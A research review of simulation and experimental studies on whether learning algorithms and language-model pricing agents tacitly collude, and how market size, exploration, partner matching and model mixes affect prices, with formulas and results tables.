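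Replacing one of three human sellers with an algorithm lowered the average price across all three games from 1.86 to 1.32, but replacing two raised it to 2.48. The algorithm used a fixed strategy that it had learned earlier. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and it charged 1 otherwise. A lone person could learn how the algorithms responded and cooperate with them, but two people first had to coordinate with each other, which they rarely managed. A program that does not learn can therefore make collusion harder in one three-seller market, although Hettich found that a different program did not make it harder in another.

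### Newer algorithms in small markets

Some deep-learning algorithms compete even when there are only two of them. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three methods in two-seller markets. Table-based Q-learners were the most prone to collusion. DQNs consistently settled on prices closer to the competitive level, as did sellers using proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the probabilities of actions in small steps. Markets in which the two sellers used different deep-learning methods were even less collusive.

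Pairs of DQNs have therefore behaved quite differently across studies. They colluded in Hettich's simulations and came close to the joint-monopoly price in those of Dawid and colleagues. The number of sellers clearly matters when everything else stays the same, but knowing that a market has two algorithmic sellers is not enough to predict whether prices will be high. Similarly, collusion disappeared at five sellers for one type of algorithm in one simulated market, so five is not a general threshold.

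Newer algorithms do not always price competitively, however. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied pairs of soft actor-critic algorithms, which can choose any price in a range rather than from a short list. They could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about ten weeks at 30 price changes an hour. In 36 percent of simulations, they learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the other simulations with high prices, a seller could typically gain only a few hundredths of a percent by cutting its price. Frick did not test larger markets, so it is unknown whether these algorithms would keep prices high among five sellers, as DQNs failed to do.

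It is also unclear which algorithms matter most in practice. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also cited simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. Werner gives some evidence that related methods are in use. Researchers at Alibaba have described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning, and 27 percent of the third-party pricing tools in one survey were described as using self-learning algorithms. The effect of adding sellers depends on how many rivals in the same market use such tools, which neither piece of evidence shows.

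An algorithm may face several rivals even if each market has only two sellers. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) simulated a platform on which each algorithm sold in several two-seller markets at once. Among table-based Q-learners, keeping the same rival throughout raised average Δ during training by 0.23 compared with constantly changing rivals. Having about three permanent rivals raised it by only 0.05, and the data were compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.07 to an increase of 0.17. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that spreading an algorithm's experience over several rivals can reduce prices even when the number of sellers in each market stays the same. Platforms that decide which sellers compete for a customer could discourage collusion this way.

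Evidence on larger markets has grown much more slowly than the number of algorithms tested. The main evidence on price-setting algorithms in markets with more than five sellers is still Hettich's 2021 simulations, which used one type of algorithm and at most ten sellers.

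## Can learners keep prices high without threats, and does that survive more agents?

Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless sellers had no way to punish a rival, yet profits stayed high in markets of up to six sellers. The classical argument about numbers does not apply to such sellers, because it depends on comparing the gain from undercutting with the punishment that follows. Sellers who have never discovered that undercutting is profitable can keep prices high without threats. They may have stopped experimenting too early, or tried the same prices at the same time and drawn the wrong conclusion. Both usually require every seller to do the same thing by chance, which becomes less likely as sellers are added. The clearest exception is sellers running identical programs with no randomness.

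### Learning that stops too early

A Q-learning agent updates only its estimate for the price it charges, so once it stops exploring, it learns nothing more about other prices. If it has underestimated the profit from undercutting, it never corrects that estimate.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, work out when this traps a whole market. Their model has n firms that remember last period's prices, explore for a fixed time and then stop. Let pᶜ be a price that gives every firm more than the competitive profit if all of them charge it. The firms will charge pᶜ forever if, when exploration ends, two conditions hold for every firm:

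- The price pᶜ has the highest estimate, both after the prices that the firms have just charged and after a period in which everyone charged pᶜ.
- After a period in which everyone charged pᶜ, no other price has an estimate above π(pᶜ)/(1 − δ), which is the value of earning the profit at pᶜ forever.

Both conditions concern only what the firms have learned, so they can hold even when undercutting is profitable. But they must hold for every firm, since a single firm that prefers another price moves the market away from pᶜ. If each firm independently had a 90 percent chance of meeting them, all firms would meet them 81 percent of the time in a market of two and 35 percent of the time in a market of ten. Real chances would not be independent, because the firms learn from the same history.

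Chica and colleagues also prove that lock-in can happen when all estimates start at zero. They follow one lucky path, on which every firm happens to choose pᶜ in every period of exploration. With m + 1 possible prices and n identical firms, the probability of lock-in is at least

$$\left[\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{e^{y_t/\beta_t}}{e^{y_t/\beta_t}+m}\,\right]^{n}$$

Here exploration lasts T − 1 periods, y is the least that a firm's estimate for pᶜ can have reached by period t, and β sets how random the firm's choices are. The expression in brackets is the contribution of one firm, so the bound shrinks exponentially as firms are added. In the first two periods y is zero and each firm picks pᶜ with probability 1/(m + 1), so the bound is never higher than (m + 1)⁻²ⁿ. With 15 prices, that limit is as follows:

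| Firms | Highest possible value of the bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 51,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 11 million |
| 4 | 1 in 2.6 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 580 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 3 × 10²³ |

In the logit market the bound falls even faster, because y is proportional to profit per firm, which drops as firms join. The bound doesn't measure how often lock-in occurs, because it leaves out every other path to lock-in. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so firms can lock in low or high prices, depending on which they happened to try.

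A second bound in the same paper covers firms whose starting estimates are random. It has the form ρ raised to the power n(m + 1)ⁿ, where ρ is below 1/(m + 1). With 15 prices, the exponent is 450 for two firms and 202,500 for four. The result also requires the learning rates used during exploration to add up to less than a quarter. The main simulations of Calvano and colleagues use a rate of 0.15, so two periods of exploration would exceed this limit. The bound proves that lock-in is possible but cannot explain those simulations.

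Adding sellers leaves more of each agent's table unexplored, so agents know less about undercutting, but this does not necessarily lead to high prices. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, agents' starting estimates favour the price that works best against rivals who choose at random. If agents learned nothing and all charged that price, the profit gain (Δ) would be about 0.4 with two sellers and about 0.2 with four. Arslan and colleagues report 0.39 for their version of the two-seller market. Ignorance alone can therefore explain some of the apparent collusion in small markets, but less of it in larger ones.

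Xu and Zhao found that continued exploration can correct this ignorance in memoryless sellers. Their proof covers two sellers in markets where the cheaper one takes every customer. Without exploration, such sellers can stay at any shared price indefinitely.

The correction can be very slow, because Q-learning values each price by future profits as well as today's. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a profit of 1 in every period is worth 20. Charging a price that earns nothing once and then returning to the good one is worth 19, so the bad price looks only 5 percent worse. Such inflated estimates interrupt undercutting. A seller cuts its price and wins the customers, but earns less than it had estimated and goes back to a higher price. Each round lowers the inflated estimates, and random exploration raises them again.

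Xu and Zhao describe the result as a random walk towards the competitive price. If exploration pushes the walk backwards on average, the expected time to reach that price grows exponentially with the distance. In their simulations, the time increased faster than exponentially with the discount factor. When just one of the two sellers was prevented from exploring unprofitable prices, prices became competitive within a manageable time. The effect of a third seller is hard to guess, because its exploration would give the others more chances to discover undercutting but also more occasions when undercutting earns less than expected.

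### Experiments that coincide

High prices can also look better than they are if sellers tend to try them at the same time. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study two sellers who each choose a high or a low price. Each seller records only its own average profit from each price and does not know that it has a rival. Each earns β if both charge the high price and γ if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Because 1 > β > γ > 0, this is a social dilemma.

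Let s_H be the share of a seller's high-price periods in which its rival also charged the high price, and s_L the matching share for the low price. The seller's average profits from the two prices are

$$V_H = \beta\, s_H, \qquad V_L = 1-(1-\gamma)\,s_L$$

Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.2. If the sellers choose independently and use each price half the time, the high price earns 0.4 on average and the low price 0.6, so both learn to charge the low price. If they always make the same choice, the high price earns 0.8 on average and the low price 0.2, so both learn to charge the high price. Douglas and colleagues prove that the high price never earns more on average than the low price when the sellers' choices are uncorrelated.

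The correlation depends on the algorithm. Sellers who keep choosing at random in a fixed share of periods end up competing. Those who explore at random for a while and then commit to one price sometimes settle on the high price, but the probability falls exponentially with the length of exploration. Two identical sellers who never choose at random always choose the same price as each other and always settle on the high price. When two sellers of this kind had different exploration settings, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games still ended with high prices, although very small changes in the settings could reverse the outcome.

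The economists Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found a related effect among Q-learners, which they called "spontaneous coupling". Arslan and colleagues explain that when one seller tries a high price and does well, the other also does well at whatever price it is charging. Their estimates then rise together, although neither is responding to the other, and frequent experimentation stops this.

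Douglas and colleagues conjecture that a larger and more varied group of sellers would be less synchronised and so less likely to reach high prices. They did not test this, but a simple case with random choices supports them. If each seller tries a high or low price at random and then keeps whichever has earned more, everyone settles on the high price only if everyone tried it. The chance of that is 25 percent with two sellers, 3 percent with five and 0.1 percent with ten.

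The conjecture seems wrong for identical sellers without randomness. Any number of sellers with the same program and the same history would make the same choice, so each would see only what happens when everyone charges the high price or everyone charges the low one. This could matter where one vendor supplies many sellers, but the sellers' profits must also match, which rarely happens in a real market. When Douglas and colleagues simulated a market with logit demand, two identical sellers of this kind charged the maximum price if demand was steady and less if it contained random noise. If each seller received separate noise, adding sellers would make it more likely that at least one chooses differently from the rest.

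### Who meets whom

Coupling requires sellers to keep meeting. Arslan and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, whose plan they registered in September 2026. Four agents sold in 16 two-seller markets, and a Q-learning table effectively set each agent's price. Keeping the same partner, rather than changing partners at random, raised average Δ during training by 0.27 (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.35), with an increase in all 20 pairs of runs.

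In half of the conditions, the part of the agent that set prices could not see the rival's price, so it could not punish a cut. Agents with permanent partners still averaged a Δ of 0.53 in these conditions, compared with 0.23 for agents with changing partners, and the gap had widened to 0.52 by the end of training. In 80 percent of the tests on permanent pairs with hidden prices, an agent that cut its price would have earned more immediately, and its rival would not have responded. When agents could see each other's prices, the final gap between permanent and changing partners was 0.15, and the data were compatible with no difference.

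Coupling is a plausible explanation, but an agent with several partners might also charge less because it responds to their average behaviour. Permanent partners developed more similar tables than non-partners. When prices were hidden, however, about half of that similarity also appeared between agents that had never met.

Population size seemed to matter less than the number of partners. In a version with only the Q-learning tables, permanent partners raised Δ by 0.36 in a population of four and by 0.40 in a population of eight, a difference well within the uncertainty. Having about three permanent partners gave little of the increase in Δ that came with having one, so most of the loss may occur between one partner and a few, with little further loss as the population grows. Every market in the experiment had two sellers, so it did not test what happens when more sellers compete for the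 same customers.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged the population much further. They placed agents on a square grid, where each played a social dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Increasing the population from 900 agents (a 30 × 30 grid) to 2,500 (50 × 50) barely changed cooperation, though it was slightly lower in the larger grids when agents explored little. More exploration reduced cooperation in grids of every size.

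Each agent had four neighbours in all of these grids, so the experiment does not show that agents can cooperate with more partners. The agents also shared one deep Q-network, which learned from everyone's experience and chose everyone's actions, so there was still only one learner as the population grew.

Weng and Lee also divided the 900 agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, so about nine in ten of an agent's neighbours belonged to a different group. Cooperation was so much lower that they had to define its collapse as falling below 15 percent, compared with 55 percent for the single network. Having separate learners may therefore hinder cooperation more than having many agents, although each group's network also had less experience to learn from. The groups coped better with heavy exploration. All the agents could see their neighbours' last actions, so some of the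 cooperation may have depended on retaliation.

Cooperation also depended on how the agents were connected. In a "small-world" network, which has some links between distant agents, cooperation was low at every level of exploration, even though agents still had four neighbours on average.

### When learners must compete

Some learners cannot hold prices high in the logit market. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* studies one such group, agents that almost never choose an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. Many standard algorithms behave this way, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. Q-learning does not, because it can accept a lower profit now to earn higher profits later.

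The paper proves that any number of these agents will eventually abandon every action that repeated elimination rules out. They first drop actions that are always worse than some alternative, then actions that are always worse once nobody plays the dropped ones, and so on. For two sellers in the logit market, only prices very close to the competitive price remain.

The same elimination works with four sellers. If nobody charges more than the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, any price above 1.61 earns less than 1.61 does, whatever the rivals charge. Once nobody charges more than 1.61, the upper limit falls to 1.42, then to 1.35 and 1.34, and approaches the competitive price of 1.33.

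In quantity competition, the theorem rules out collusion between two sellers but not among three. In the linear market, where the price is A − Q and production costs nothing, no seller ever gains by producing more than A/2. With two sellers, each knows its rival will produce at most A/2, so producing less than A/4 is a mistake. Further rounds of elimination leave only the competitive output of A/3. With three sellers, a seller's two rivals could together produce anywhere from 0 to A, so any output up to A/2 could be the best response. Elimination therefore stops after the first round, and the joint-monopoly output of A/6 per seller survives, though this does not mean the sellers would collude.

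The number of sellers also affects whether learning settles down. Suppose that quantity-setting sellers all respond to their rivals' latest outputs with the most profitable output. If everyone starts one unit above the competitive output, everyone next produces (n − 1)/2 units below it. With two sellers the error halves each round. With three it never shrinks, and with four it grows by half each round until someone reaches a limit. Sellers can avoid these swings by moving only a fraction λ of the way each time, provided that

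$$\lambda < \frac{4}{n+1}$$

The limit is 0.36 with ten sellers and 0.04 with a hundred, so a larger market needs more cautious learners.

In the logit market, by contrast, errors fade faster as sellers are added. If all rivals raise their prices one cent above the competitive level, a seller's best response rises by 0.42 cents in a market of two, 0.24 cents in a market of four and 0.10 cents in a market of ten. So adding learners does not always make learning less stable. Instability is also not collusion, because output swings above the competitive level as well as below it. Both calculations assume that sellers can work out their best response, but a Q-learner has to discover it by trial and error.

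### Whether to call it collusion

Calvano and colleagues, like the economist Joseph Harrington, use a strict definition of collusion, under which high prices without punishment are a failure to optimise. That description fits lock-in and the hidden-price markets of Arslan and colleagues, where most permanent partners could have earned more by cutting their prices. But customers still pay the high price, and a regulator who looks only for punishment would miss these cases. Checking for profitable price cuts that nobody is making would catch most of them.

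Tests for punishment can also overstate it. When a rival cuts its price, a seller will often want to cut its own just to protect this period's profit. In most conditions where agents could see the rival's cut, Arslan and colleagues attribute between a third and a half of the apparent punishment to this ordinary response. Researchers comparing punishment across market sizes would have to work out the ordinary response separately for each size.

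*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) argues that prices can stay high even when sellers neither make threats nor fail to optimise. In its model, one seller adopts a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have. The other seller then draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does. If this earns the second seller at least as much as pricing at random would, both sellers make a substantial share of the monopoly revenue.

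In a simplified example, one customer per period buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1, and production costs nothing. The second seller charges exactly 1 in 37 percent of periods. In the rest it draws a price between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that the first seller expects to earn 0.37 from any price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The first seller then makes the sale whenever the second charges 1, and the second makes it in all other periods. Without any threats, each earns about 0.37 per period, for a total of 0.74, whereas competition would give them almost nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that if the first seller uses a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, there is an equilibrium with near-monopoly prices in which neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm.

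These results are for two sellers, and the example would probably fail with a third seller. If two learners both charged just below 1, they would share the customers that the fixed-distribution seller leaves them, and either could take all of those customers by charging slightly less.

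## Do language-model sellers show the same effect of numbers?

Language models also seem to collude less in larger markets, at least once there are more than three sellers. The most direct evidence comes from tests of one fairly small model, and the published figures exaggerate the decline because they compare prices in every market with the competitive price for two sellers. In markets with four sellers, changing the model affects the outcome about as much as going from three sellers to five does.

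### From two sellers to five

High prices are well established with two sellers. Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 in the logit market for 300 periods, 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for maximum long-run profit, but the first repeated this goal while the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts, and profits came close to the joint-monopoly level under the first. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, set to reason at length. Its average price was 1.79, above the competitive price of 1.47, and its average profit gain (Δ) was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's.

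*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this market from two sellers to five. Every seller ran the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each period, the prompt gave the model its cost, the number of sellers, a discount factor of 0.95, its latest pricing plan and up to 100 periods of history, including its rivals' prices. The model had to infer from the history how customers respond to prices. Each market size had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 periods in a row, which Keppo and colleagues treat as sustained collusion.

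The reported prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. All four percentages use the two-seller competitive price of about 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the percentages understate how far prices in the larger markets were above the competitive level. The table below compares each price with the benchmarks for its own market size. The values of Δ assume that every seller charged the price shown.

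| Sellers | Price | Reported rise above competitive price | Rise above own competitive price | Δ | Periods until prices agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 | never |

Measured against the right benchmarks, four sellers charged about as far above the competitive price as two did, and five still charged 15 percent more than they would have under competition. Δ declines only after three sellers, and it ends at about 0.36 instead of near zero. Prices set by deep Q-networks in the same market fell almost to the competitive level at five sellers.

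The five-seller price of 1.51 also understates what the average seller charged. Those runs never settled, so Keppo and colleagues took the lowest of the five prices in period 1,000 of each run and averaged these across runs.

Prices can stay above the competitive level without collusion. Two sellers prompted to care only about the current period settled at 1.47, which shows that the model could find the competitive price in a small market. Keppo and colleagues did not repeat this check with five sellers. If all five charged 1.51, one of them could have earned about 11 percent more that period by cutting its price to 1.36, but the models may not have discovered this. The researchers also did not force a seller to cut its price to see whether the others would punish it, so it is unclear whether sellers were colluding in the strict sense even in the smaller markets.

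The three-seller result is ambiguous for a different reason. The joint-monopoly price for three sellers in this market is exactly 2.00, so the models may have found the most profitable common price or settled on a round number that happened to match it. Fish and colleagues reduced this problem in their own experiment by changing the currency scale between runs, so that the same round number was not always equally profitable. Without a similar check, the rise from two sellers to three is weak evidence that a third seller helps collusion, though it is better evidence that a third seller did not prevent it.

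### How long agreement takes

Prices also took longer to agree when there were more sellers. The criterion requires 100 periods of agreement, so the average run must have reached agreement after about 95 periods with two sellers, 108 with three and 442 with four. The difference between two and three sellers is small compared with the variation between runs, so the clear increase is from three sellers to four.

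Part of this increase arises because more sellers create more chances for a stray price. If each seller independently strays from the common price in 1 percent of periods, the chance that 100 consecutive periods contain no stray price is 13 percent with two sellers, 2 percent with four and 0.7 percent with five. A market of five could therefore fail the test even if each seller strayed no more often than in a market of two.

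Agreeing on a price is also different from colluding. The two sellers who cared only about the current period settled on the competitive price after 159 periods on average, sooner than the two patient sellers reached agreement. In the four-seller market that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, prices kept moving between about 1.55 and 1.65 during the periods the researchers counted as collusion. For customers, a market where five sellers never quite agree on a price may be little different.

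It is also possible that five sellers would have agreed eventually. They did not agree within 1,000 periods in any of the ten runs, but even if a quarter of such markets reached agreement in that time, ten failures in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time.

### Do the models' written reasons explain the decline?

Keppo and colleagues attribute the growing difficulty of collusion to strategic uncertainty rather than to limits on what the model can compute. This is plausible because, at a discount factor of 0.95, the confidence that a cautious seller needs in each rival rises from about 5 percent with two sellers to 44 percent with five, even though collusion is an equilibrium in all four markets. Strategic uncertainty does not explain why three sellers charged higher prices than two did, although the attraction of a round number might.

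Their evidence for this explanation is what the models wrote. In a three-seller market, one model justified a price of 2.00 by noting that it matched the competitors' prices. With four sellers, a model wrote about testing the upper end of a price range, and with five, models wrote about being undercut and a "race to the bottom".

These quotations come from particular runs, and Keppo and colleagues did not count how often each kind of reason appeared at each market size. Mentions of price wars were also not limited to markets where coordination failed, since one model in a successful two-seller market wrote that it wanted to avoid a "ruinous price war". Each model reads the price history before it writes, so unstable prices could have led to its defensive reasons rather than resulted from them.

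An experiment by Fish and colleagues better shows how much the text matters. They returned to an early period of a completed run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average, or about 5 percent of the joint-monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Written plans therefore affect prices, but the effect was modest, and each trial also erased the model's notes on what it had learned.

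A similar experiment could test the explanation based on strategic uncertainty. Researchers could give five sellers plans that express confidence in their rivals and see whether prices settle. They could also tell each seller truthfully that its rivals run the same model, which should reduce its uncertainty about how they will act.

Lee found cases where what the models wrote was misleading. Some markets of four DeepSeek sellers settled near the competitive price and others well above it, but the models described both outcomes as tacit collusion. In four markets of Gemini sellers, prices froze at 3.00, so high that each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The models still described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. If a model can be wrong about whether it is colluding successfully, its explanation of why collusion is difficult is weak evidence on its own.

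A simpler explanation for at least part of the decline may be that larger markets give the model more to read. A full history contains the seller's own price, sales and profit for each of 100 periods, along with each rival's price, for a total of 400 numbers with two sellers and 700 with five. This increase is far smaller than the growth of a Q-learning table, but it may still matter to a model of this size. Giving the model only its rivals' average and lowest prices would keep the history the same length in every market. This would help show how much of the decline comes from difficulty reading the market rather than difficulty trusting the other sellers.

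### Four sellers and four models

Lee kept the number of sellers at four and varied the models, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was the cheapest model its company offered in September 2026, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The figures below cover the last 50 periods, when the competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price was 2.05. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods included a price change of more than half a cent.

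| Sellers in the market | Average Δ | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
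| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In markets where all four sellers ran the same model, Claude sellers captured on average 79 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion, Gemini sellers 72 percent, and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. Few DeepSeek markets were close to that average. About half ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2.

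GPT sellers captured nothing, though not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where so many customers left that the sellers earned very little. Customers were worse off than under a joint monopoly. The models' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals' prices, so one price change could move the whole market.

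The same problem affects Keppo and colleagues' result for pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers. These pairs charged 2.31 on average, which is above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93 for two sellers. The researchers describe this as a more extreme outcome than the DeepSeek pairs' 1.80, but if both sellers charged 2.31, their Δ would be about 0.14, compared with 0.91 for the DeepSeek pairs. The GPT-5-mini pairs harmed customers more but made much less extra profit by doing so.

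Lee's experiment did not include markets with fewer than four sellers, so it cannot show how much having four sellers weakened coordination for any of these models. But two of the four models usually kept prices high, which human sellers in groups of four rarely do when they cannot talk. The Claude markets settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, while the four DeepSeek-R1 sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment needed more than 400. The two experiments used different prompts and definitions of stability, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

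But averages from small numbers of runs can be unreliable. Lee collected the 20 runs for each market in two batches of ten on consecutive days. Average Δ in the all-DeepSeek market was 0.04 in the first batch and 0.43 in the second. In the market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, it was 0.05 and then 0.65. Keppo and colleagues used only ten runs per market size, but their runs varied much less, so their averages are more reliable for the model and prompt they tested. Other models might respond differently to the number of sellers.

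### Why four sellers could keep prices high

The opening prices explain much of the difference between models. Every Gemini seller began at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both well above the joint-monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods as sellers reacted to one another. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers mostly kept the prices they had reached.

These sellers also rarely punished rivals for undercutting them after the early periods. Lee found that in the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their own price in the next period about half of the time. Later, Gemini sellers did so 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers 18 percent. In an all-Claude market with an average price of 1.91, a seller that cut its price to 1.54 would raise its profit by about 50 percent if the others kept their prices the same.

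High prices in these markets may therefore result more from sellers having stopped experimenting than from any threat of retaliation, much as with some simpler learning algorithms. The usual argument about numbers would then be weaker. But most of the price cuts Lee observed were small, and a seller might respond more strongly to a cut of 37 cents. Fish and colleagues' analysis of their GPT-4 pairs gives some support to this possibility. With the prompt that produced higher prices, a seller tended to charge about 10 cents less after its rival had charged a dollar less, and the effect faded over several periods. That response seems too weak to deter a determined price-cutter, but an average over ordinary price changes may not show how a model would react to a serious attempt to undercut it.

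### Mixing models in one market

Lee did not find that mixing different models generally makes a market more competitive, although it should if sellers coordinate partly because they reason alike. Average Δ was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Which models were present mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a Δ of 0.92, higher than either model reached by itself. Prices were also higher when Gemini was added to a DeepSeek market, probably because Gemini started high and stopped cutting its price early. Claude and DeepSeek together did worse than the average of their separate markets. None of these comparisons was statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of tests. The market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive by one of the two tests Lee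 used, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price.

GPT had the clearest effect on whether prices settled. They settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices moving in nearly every market, even alongside Gemini, although prices almost always settled in markets with only Gemini sellers. Even one GPT seller may make prices less likely to settle, since they did so in only 5 of the 20 runs with one seller of each model.

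This suggests another way the number of sellers could matter. If a quarter of all sellers used such an unstable model, and markets drew their sellers at random, at least one would appear in 44 percent of two-seller markets, 68 percent of four-seller markets and 94 percent of ten-seller markets. Larger markets would then be less stable even if the number of sellers had no effect on how any model behaved. Their prices would not necessarily be lower, because unstable prices can drift up as well as down.

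Keppo and colleagues were more optimistic about variety in their study of two-seller markets. When they paired a patient seller with one that considered only the current period, prices fell from 22 to 10 percent above the competitive level. When one seller could not see the other's past prices, prices fell to 7 percent above it. Pairs of a language model and a Q-learning algorithm never settled, and the lower of their two prices ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level.

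The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues mostly changed a seller's goal, information or type of algorithm, while all of Lee's sellers had the same goal and information. The closest match to Lee's experiment paired the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter version. As in Lee's experiment, variety hardly affected the average price, which was 1.78 instead of 1.80, although agreement took 458 periods instead of 195. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of quantity-setting models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs from the same provider.

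Even the finding that different goals and information reduce collusion depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the average price from 2.31 to 2.00. But since 2.31 was far too high to maximize profit, the lower price would have increased Δ from about 0.14 to 0.96. Hiding one seller's price history lowered the price to 2.09, for a Δ of about 0.83. Both changes helped customers and also made the sellers' pricing more profitable.

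The studies disagree about which seller earns more. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that kept prices up tended to earn less than the partner that priced slightly below it. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average when paired with DeepSeek sellers, which charged 1.79 and earned more. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts, and the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting also charged less and earned more. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, however, the larger DeepSeek model first established a high price and later moved to about 1.75, while the smaller one stayed near 1.80. At those prices, the larger model would earn about 15 percent more. A model that leads prices up therefore does not have to earn less than its followers if it later undercuts them.

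### Five and six firms that choose quantities

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested GPT-4 in markets where firms choose how much to produce. Each firm could also invest up to a fifth of its initial profit to lower its production cost. The models saw total output, the price and their own results, but not how much each rival produced.

With two equal firms, average prices ranged from 10 to more than 80 percent above the Nash equilibrium. With five firms, the range was 12 to 32 percent, and with six it was about 8 to 20 percent. This looks like a large number effect, but the same percentage increase is worth more to firms in the larger markets. In equilibrium, each of the two equal firms keeps half of the price as its margin over production cost. The average margin, weighted by output, is only 25 percent of the price in the five-firm market and 21 percent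 in the six-firm market. If costs stay at their equilibrium level, the increases in price and margin compare as follows:

| Firms | Runs | Price above Nash equilibrium | Approximate rise in average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10% to over 80% | 20% to over 160% |
| 5 | 3 | 12% to 32% | 50% to 130% |
| 6 | 3 | 8% to 20% | 40% to 100% |

Measured this way, the ranges overlap, and there is little sign that collusion disappeared with five or six firms. Δ cannot show whether it did, because this market has no joint-monopoly price. Customers spend the same total amount whatever the price, so firms can always increase their joint profit by producing less.

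The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of firms, because the firms in the larger markets had very different sizes. Shares ranged from 35 down to 5 percent in the five-firm market and from 31 down to about 5 percent in the six-firm market. Average margins in the five-firm market were the same as they would be with four equal firms. In that market, the four largest firms produced less than their equilibrium output, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. A small firm can take advantage of high prices because its extra output barely lowers them.

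Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the firms restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 found the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against an opponent that always played it, and in the markets made up entirely of GPT-4 firms it nearly always chose the most profitable investment. The researchers also calculated that the five firms would reach the equilibrium within six rounds if each responded optimally to the others' latest output. This shows that the firms could have reached the competitive outcome, but not that the models recognised it and chose to avoid it. Learning against one predictable opponent is much easier than against four that keep changing their output.

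They then replaced the largest firm with a program that always made the most profitable response to its rivals' last output. Prices in the five-firm market moved closer to the equilibrium, and replacing the two largest firms brought prices almost to the equilibrium. In the six-firm market, replacing one firm kept prices within 5 percent of the equilibrium, and replacing two removed the remaining increase. The programs controlled a large share of output, so this does not show that one or two small competitors could have the same effect.

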